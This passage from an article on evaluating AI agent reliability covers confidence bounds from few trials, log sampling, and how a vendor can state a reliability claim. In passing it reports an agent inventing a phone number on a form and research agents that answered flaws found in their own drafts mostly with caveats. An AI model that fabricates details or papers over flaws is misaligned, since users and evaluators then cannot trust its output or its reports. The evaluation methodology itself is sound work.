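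One success supports a reliability of only 5%. The researchers had also held two rehearsals to fix problems with the setup. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a result like this shows what an agent can do but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. That is enough for some purposes. Apple, for example, needs to know whether agents can submit apps almost unaided, because a spammer who can send in hundreds of apps doesn't need most of them to succeed.

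A few failures are also weak evidence if an evaluator only counts them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both submissions, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. From the count alone, two failures in two attempts can't rule out a true success rate as high as about 78%.

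The logs are stronger evidence. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their reviews of their own drafts had never recommended acceptance. When these reviews found a flaw in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. An agent that responds this way to criticism would probably fail on other questions too. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions in a different harness.

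That is good evidence about how these agents fail, but two questions are too few to support the paper's broader suggestion that current frontier models cannot answer research questions that take weeks. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues released what material they could so that other experts can judge it.

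Reviewers who read logs closely also have to sample, because the logs of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Cuadron and colleagues suggest concentrating on actions that change something, which made up only 14–18% of steps in τ-bench. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action of this kind cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for actions that only looked something up. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because its grader checks the final database, which look-ups can't change. The advice is still sensible for reviewers with limited time, because a deleted record usually does more harm than an unnecessary search.

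The two strategies work best together. Reading a few runs closely can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, and evaluators can then use a larger sample to measure how often it happens. After finding the invented phone number, for example, an evaluator could give agents several hundred short forms with missing details and count how often they make something up.

### Stating the claim

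A reliability claim needs enough detail for someone else to see what it covers. Suppose a vendor tests its agent on 61 billing systems and two of the projects fail. The vendor could defend the following claim:

| Element | What the vendor states |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 61 billing systems, drawn at random from its customers, with one run on each |
| Conditions | The model and harness versions, the two-week limit, the budget and every human intervention |
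| Readings | Before each run, the company chose between cheaper changes and faster training of new engineers |
| Grader | Company records of the chosen measure and of wrong charges, with independent engineers rechecking all 61 verdicts |
| Observation period | Twelve months after each run, with no company dropping out |
| Confidence | 59 successes, so at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence |

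Leaving out any of these elements can make the 90% misleading. If the engineers had rechecked only 20 verdicts and found no mistakes, the grader's error rate could still be as high as 14%, more than the failure rate the vendor wants to rule out. If six companies had dropped out after three months, the vendor would have to count them as open cases instead of successes.

The vendor must also count every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about AI-written papers that pass peer review. Such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many, announce the one that a conference accepts and never mention the rest. A vendor could do the same by running 200 projects and reporting the best 61. Registering the list of companies before the first run would prevent this.

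The claim applies to the agent the vendor tested. If the vendor replaces the model during the twelve months of observation, as it probably will, customers will be buying an agent with no record of its own. The old results can serve only as prior evidence, and the vendor has to explain why the new model should fail no more often than the old one.
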